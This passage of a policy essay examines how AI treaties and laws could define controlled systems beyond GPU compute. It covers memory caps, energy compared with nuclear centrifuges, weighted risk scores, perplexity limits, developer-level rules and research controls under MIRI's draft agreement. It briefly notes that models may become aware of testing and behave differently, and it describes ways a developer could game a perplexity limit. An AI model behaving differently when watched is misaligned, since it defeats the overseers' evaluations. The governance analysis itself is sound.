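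MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, also has a limit that doesn't require counting operations. It covers any cluster whose accelerators have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. Any machine that runs a large model has to store its parameters, so a similar limit could work for memory arrays and optical computers. Reaching 1,280 gigabytes would take about 40,000 of TetraMem's planned analog chips, while a human brain emulation that tracks individual neurons would need about 6,000 times that much memory. But a model with 100 billion parameters fits in 50 gigabytes, so someone could run 25 copies of a stolen one without reaching the limit.

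### Energy, and the example of the centrifuge

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why regulators might track energy. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Regulators can track large pretraining runs through the hardware and electricity they use, and can roughly predict the results from scaling laws. Tracking and prediction both become harder if progress comes from something other than larger pretraining runs, or from machines that use much less power.

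Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar change. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium for bombs partly by gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The main diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long. Later, several countries developed centrifuges, which separate the gas by spinning it at high speed and use about a fiftieth of the energy.

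Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making enough material for one bomb takes about 5,000 of them. Diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit and a centrifuge about 50, so for one bomb a year the average power is

diffusion: 5,000 × 2,400 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1,400 kilowatts

centrifuges: 5,000 × 50 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 29 kilowatts.

A real diffusion plant used far more than this because the method is practical only at large scale. The centrifuge figure is less than half the 63 kilowatts that the hypothetical brain-like machine would use for a training run of 10^26 operations. Size and power use were no longer reliable signs of a bomb programme.

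Governments adapted by watching other things. In the 1980s, supplier countries added detailed lists of centrifuge components to their export controls, and in 1992 they added goods that also have non-nuclear uses, such as high-strength steel and precision machine tools. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, adopted stronger inspection rules in 1997. In countries that accept these rules, inspectors can look for undeclared nuclear material and interview operators, as Scher and colleagues explain. The agency also uses intelligence from member states, including satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment.

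These changes helped but came late. Pakistan had already built a centrifuge programme with stolen European designs. Iraq's secret programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991, had relied heavily on electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War as too inefficient. Officials who watched only the best available technology would have missed it. A country shut out of the GPU market might likewise use machines too inefficient for any company to buy.

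AI training is harder to verify than uranium enrichment, which is an important limit to the comparison. Every enrichment plant has to process uranium, so inspectors can weigh what goes in and out, and a swab from a wall can pick up particles that reveal undeclared work. Training an AI leaves no such residue, and its product is a file that anyone with access can copy. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, argues that the difficulty of verification makes AI enforcement fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. Governments could also learn from failures of nuclear control, but MIRI believes they could not learn from failures of a ban on superintelligence.

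### Lists, purposes and the Chemical Weapons Convention

A list of controlled technologies is easy to obey, since a company can look up its product, but hard to keep current. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement describes a technical body that could update most definitions unless the United States or China vetoed the change, and a conference that would review the whole agreement every three years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. It cites the EU's scientific panel, which can alert regulators to a risky model that the numerical thresholds miss.

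The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has three schedules of chemicals that members must declare and open to routine inspection. Its definition of a chemical weapon goes beyond these schedules to cover any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, since cities use it to treat drinking water, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb.

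This definition covers chemicals that are not on the list. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Novichok agents were not listed at the time, which affected routine inspections, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Members added them to the list the following year.

MIRI's draft likewise combines a broad ban with narrower definitions for inspectors. Because intent is hard to prove, the other parties will assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the draft's limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. AI development on an unlisted optical computer could therefore break the treaty even if inspectors were not required to visit it.

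Purpose is a weaker guide for AI than for chemicals. A tonne of nerve agent has no plausible peaceful use, whereas the same copy of an AI model might help design either a vaccine or a pathogen. A developer with good intentions could also create something dangerous. Scher and colleagues say their agreement has to prevent developers from making superintelligence by accident, which a definition based on purpose cannot do alone.

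### Watson's weighted score

Another approach, proposed in *Beyond Compute* (Watson, 2025), is to score every AI system from 0 to 10 on thirteen factors and add up the weighted scores. Watson argues that limits on compute alone could push developers towards methods that are less transparent and harder to govern. Watson names biological organoids and photonic chips as technologies that could make compute thresholds obsolete or hard to audit.

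| Weight of each factor | Factors |
|---|---|
| 11% | Emergent capabilities; autonomy |
| 9% | Algorithmic efficiency; compute used to run the system; open-source availability |
| 8% | Alignment with human values; deceptiveness |
| 7% | Training compute; architecture and size; novel architectures and substrates |
| 6% | Distributed training |
| 4% | Training data; use of external tools |

The framework counts unusual hardware under its factor for novel architectures and substrates, which has the same weight as training compute. An assessor would therefore have to ask about the hardware, which no current AI law requires. But this factor also covers mixture-of-experts designs, so an ordinary model such as DeepSeek-V3 would score points on it too.

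A bigger problem is that the total can hide very high scores on individual factors. A neuron culture that found food on a small grid could get the full 10 for its substrate, but that would add only 0.7 to its total. A system with 10 for emergent capabilities, autonomy and deceptiveness and 0 for everything else would total 3.0, while one with an unremarkable 4 on every factor would total 4.0 and seem more worrying. Regulators could avoid this by investigating any system with a very high score on a dangerous factor, whatever its total.

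Watson doesn't set a total score at which legal duties would begin, or explain whether good alignment raises or lowers the score. Several factors also depend on judgement, so companies and regulators would probably dispute them. The framework is more useful as a checklist for experts than as a legal threshold.

### Testing what finished systems can do

A capability test can apply to an AI system whether it runs on GPUs or optical processors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a threshold based on how well a model finds software vulnerabilities. Outsiders can repeat such a test, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring a developer's computers.

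However, the results are available only after training, which may be too late. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before it produces a model that is dangerous to run, because once such a model exists, governments would need more invasive controls on inference. In their plan, the technical body tests new models mainly to decide whether to change the training limits.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a general measure that developers could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants them to compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log(p), and perplexity is

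perplexity = e^(average loss).

Pachocki proposes limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast of "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

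Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the perplexity of its models without making them more capable. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character.

Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to text that contains the letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

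Perplexity also leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Larsen and colleagues think this training could plausibly already turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still support a perplexity limit as a standard that companies could improve over time.

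Perplexity would work for a language model trained on optical hardware, but not for a system that had learned in some other way. People, for example, are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, so an emulated chemist would probably score poorly.

Broader tests reduce this problem. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and an emulated person could take most tests that are written in words. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no existing measure is a true scale of capability, on which each extra point always means the same improvement. This is a serious problem for claims about how fast AI is improving, but it matters less for a legal threshold, which only has to separate more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones.

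*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also becoming harder as models improve, especially for the abilities that matter most to AI research. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, which could make their behaviour in a test less informative. Regulators can use capability tests to learn whether an unusual machine they already know about is dangerous, but they need another way to find a system that its developer keeps entirely secret.

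### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. The rules could cover, for example, any company whose annual spending on AI research or compute exceeds a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems at the time.

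Their main example of what a compute threshold misses is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. It outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They also list questions that any definition of training compute has to settle, including whether a failed training run counts and whether the law covers a small model built with a better design that a large regulated model discovered.

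They also ask whether all the computation counts as training if a model keeps learning after its release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests that continual learning could make the idea of a single, finished "model" outdated. That idea is already outdated for a neuromorphic chip that keeps changing its own connections. A law that regulates companies could avoid these questions and also cover matters outside any one model, such as how a developer protects secret algorithms.

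*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against generic company thresholds, such as headcount. DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build an influential model. A large company in another industry, meanwhile, may only be experimenting with AI. Spending on AI is a better measure than headcount because it separates a company's AI work from the rest of its business.

A spending threshold would work for unconventional hardware while that hardware remains expensive to develop, provided that the law counted the money as AI spending even if, for example, an optical computing company described its work as physics or telecommunications. If the hardware became cheap, a threshold designed for the largest developers would miss a small group using it, which is the main worry about unconventional machines. Even with GPUs, enough chips to perform 10^24 operations in a year cost about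 $2.5 million, while frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Inspectors could check a company's spending through audited accounts, but they would need access to the company to learn what the money paid for. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It also measures how much of its AI research is done by AI, which would remain a useful warning sign whatever hardware the company used.

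A rule that applies to only some of a company's work must define which work it covers. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for plans that limit the compute spent on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Treating them this way is sensible for today's companies, whose progress depends on large experiments, but it would be wrong for a small team developing a machine that hardly uses conventional compute.

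### Restricting research

MIRI's draft controls research directly. One reason Scher and colleagues give is that methods other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would probably need far less compute, so limits on training and chips would not stop them.

The draft restricts research that would materially advance superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

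- better training methods for general-purpose AI, including ones that need far less compute
- distributed training that could avoid monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

A "Research Controls" division would sort this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody may do. It could also change the categories, subject to veto. Applied work such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for specific tasks would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

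The last two kinds would affect much of the hardware described in the earlier sections. Lightmatter, EnCharge and the Peking University team are all trying to make AI arithmetic faster or more efficient. Efficient chips make a data centre easier to hide, so the draft doesn't require proof that the chips are dangerous. Work on living neurons and brain emulation fits the categories less clearly. Scher and colleagues say restrictions could later extend to brain mapping and brain-inspired AI if either seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

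Each country would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalise violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum. The draft also draws on the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed in peaceful research.

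The number of people to watch depends on how broadly governments define the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the most relevant hardware companies employ around a million, and at least several million people have basic technical knowledge of AI. A large intelligence service could watch 5,000 people, but watching a million would require a very different kind of government programme.

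Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but they admit that work on an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few researchers using commonly available hardware. Research controls are therefore weakest in the same cases where chip controls fail. Researchers working in secret would still find it harder to recruit people, publish results or learn from other laboratories, which could slow their work considerably.

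Inspectors could follow up a suspicion with a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. A country would have to open the site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. To check on each other, the United States and China would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

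### How broad the definitions should be

A narrow definition makes clear what is forbidden, but it goes out of date when someone builds a different kind of machine. Broadening the definition makes it last longer but also covers people with no interest in dangerous AI. A rule against anything that learns could apply to neuroscience laboratories, and a rule against efficient processors could stop work on telephones and hearing aids. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even their definition of AI may be too broad and say it needs refining to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers.

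The civil-liberties objection is that a broad definition gives officials power over people who have done nothing dangerous. The draft would forbid teaching, publishing or funding prohibited research. Penalties might have to be severe, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The results of the technical body's model tests would be secret by default, so the public could not easily judge whether the restrictions were still necessary. Officials could also use these powers, which might last for decades, to watch political opponents or protect favoured companies.

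The draft's precedents show that this concern is realistic. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided the question. Until 1996 the United States also controlled cryptography as a weapon, although banks and online shops needed it to protect their customers.

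Scher and colleagues reply that continuing without an agreement carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, they write, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in the world. They also argue that without research restrictions, better algorithms would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Governments would then have to monitor those computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is possible. The first argument depends on superintelligence being close enough to justify emergency powers. The second is stronger because it compares research controls with an even more intrusive form of monitoring. Neither argument shows that officials would give up the powers once they were no longer needed.

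**Expiry dates.** Restrictions could lapse unless governments renew them. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, though a country may withdraw with 12 months' notice. An expiry date is only a partial safeguard because governments can extend a temporary treaty indefinitely, as members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995 after its initial 25-year term. An expiry date could also end a necessary ban because two governments were quarrelling about something else. Governments could reduce both problems by keeping the central ban permanent and giving each addition to the list its own expiry date. Controls on optical processors might then lapse after five years unless officials showed that the processors had become more capable.

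**Early-warning reviews.** Watson proposes that a varied group of experts meet twice a year to look for new developments. For unconventional hardware, much of the evidence would come from published papers and company announcements, so a review would not need power over researchers. Watson warns that drawing attention to alternatives could encourage people to pursue them or governments to respond with harsher controls. The panel might have to keep some findings confidential, which would make it harder for the public to hold the panel to account.

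Restrictions could begin only when a technology has demonstrated a specific scale or capability. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a plant that makes unlisted organic chemicals generally has to declare itself only if it produces more than 200 tonnes a year. For AI hardware, the trigger might be a language model trained without GPUs that matches one trained with 10^22 operations on GPUs. For living neurons, it might be a culture that retains a difficult skill for months. Today's neuron cultures and optical processors would remain unrestricted because none has come close to these thresholds.

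Scher and colleagues use a looser condition for brain-inspired research: that it seems likely to lead to superintelligence. This would let officials act earlier, but also let them restrict a field based on a prediction. Requiring a demonstrated result would be harder to abuse, although someone could keep the result secret or go from a modest success to a dangerous one before governments responded.

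For optical and analog processors, that risk seems acceptable over the next decade. A successful prototype would still need factories, memory and software, which would give regulators time to act. Brain emulation needs an earlier trigger, since the first working human emulation could be copied within a week. Governments could begin controls when researchers produce a mouse emulation that retains what the original animal had learned, long before anyone could scan a human brain in enough detail to emulate it.
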